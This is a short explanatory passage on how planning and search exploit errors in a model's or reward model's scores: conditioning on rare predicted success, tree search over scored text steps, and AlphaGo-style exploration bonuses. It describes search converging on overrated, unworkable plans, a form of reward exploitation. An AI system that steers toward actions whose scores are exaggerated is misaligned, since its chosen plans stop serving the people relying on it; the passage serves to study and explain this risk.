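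The reply is convincing for mild conditions, but the warning still applies when success is very rare. Suppose the only workable plan has a probability of 10^(−8), and the model mistakenly gives a probability of 10^(−6) to an unworkable plan that it predicts will succeed. If we condition on predicted success, 99 percent of the samples are the unworkable plan. If ordinary plans succeeded 30 percent of the time, the unworkable plan would be only about one sample in 300,000.

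In tree search with a language model, the language model samples possible next steps of a solution, and a reward model scores the partial texts. Adding a sentence to a text has only one possible outcome, so the errors come from the scores rather than from missing outcomes. If one step in 1,000 gets a greatly exaggerated score, a search that considers 50 steps has a 5 percent chance of including such a step, while a search that considers 1,000 has a 63 percent chance.

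Game programs in the style of AlphaGo discourage improbable actions by making the exploration bonus proportional to the model's probability p for the action:

average reward + c p √N / (1 + n)

Suppose the usual actions average 0.5, an untried action starts at 0, and c is 1. The planner then first tries an action with p = 0.001 after about 250,000 simulations. If that action's score is exaggerated, the planner keeps returning to it. The penalty protects a short search from this mistake, but a long enough search will still make it.
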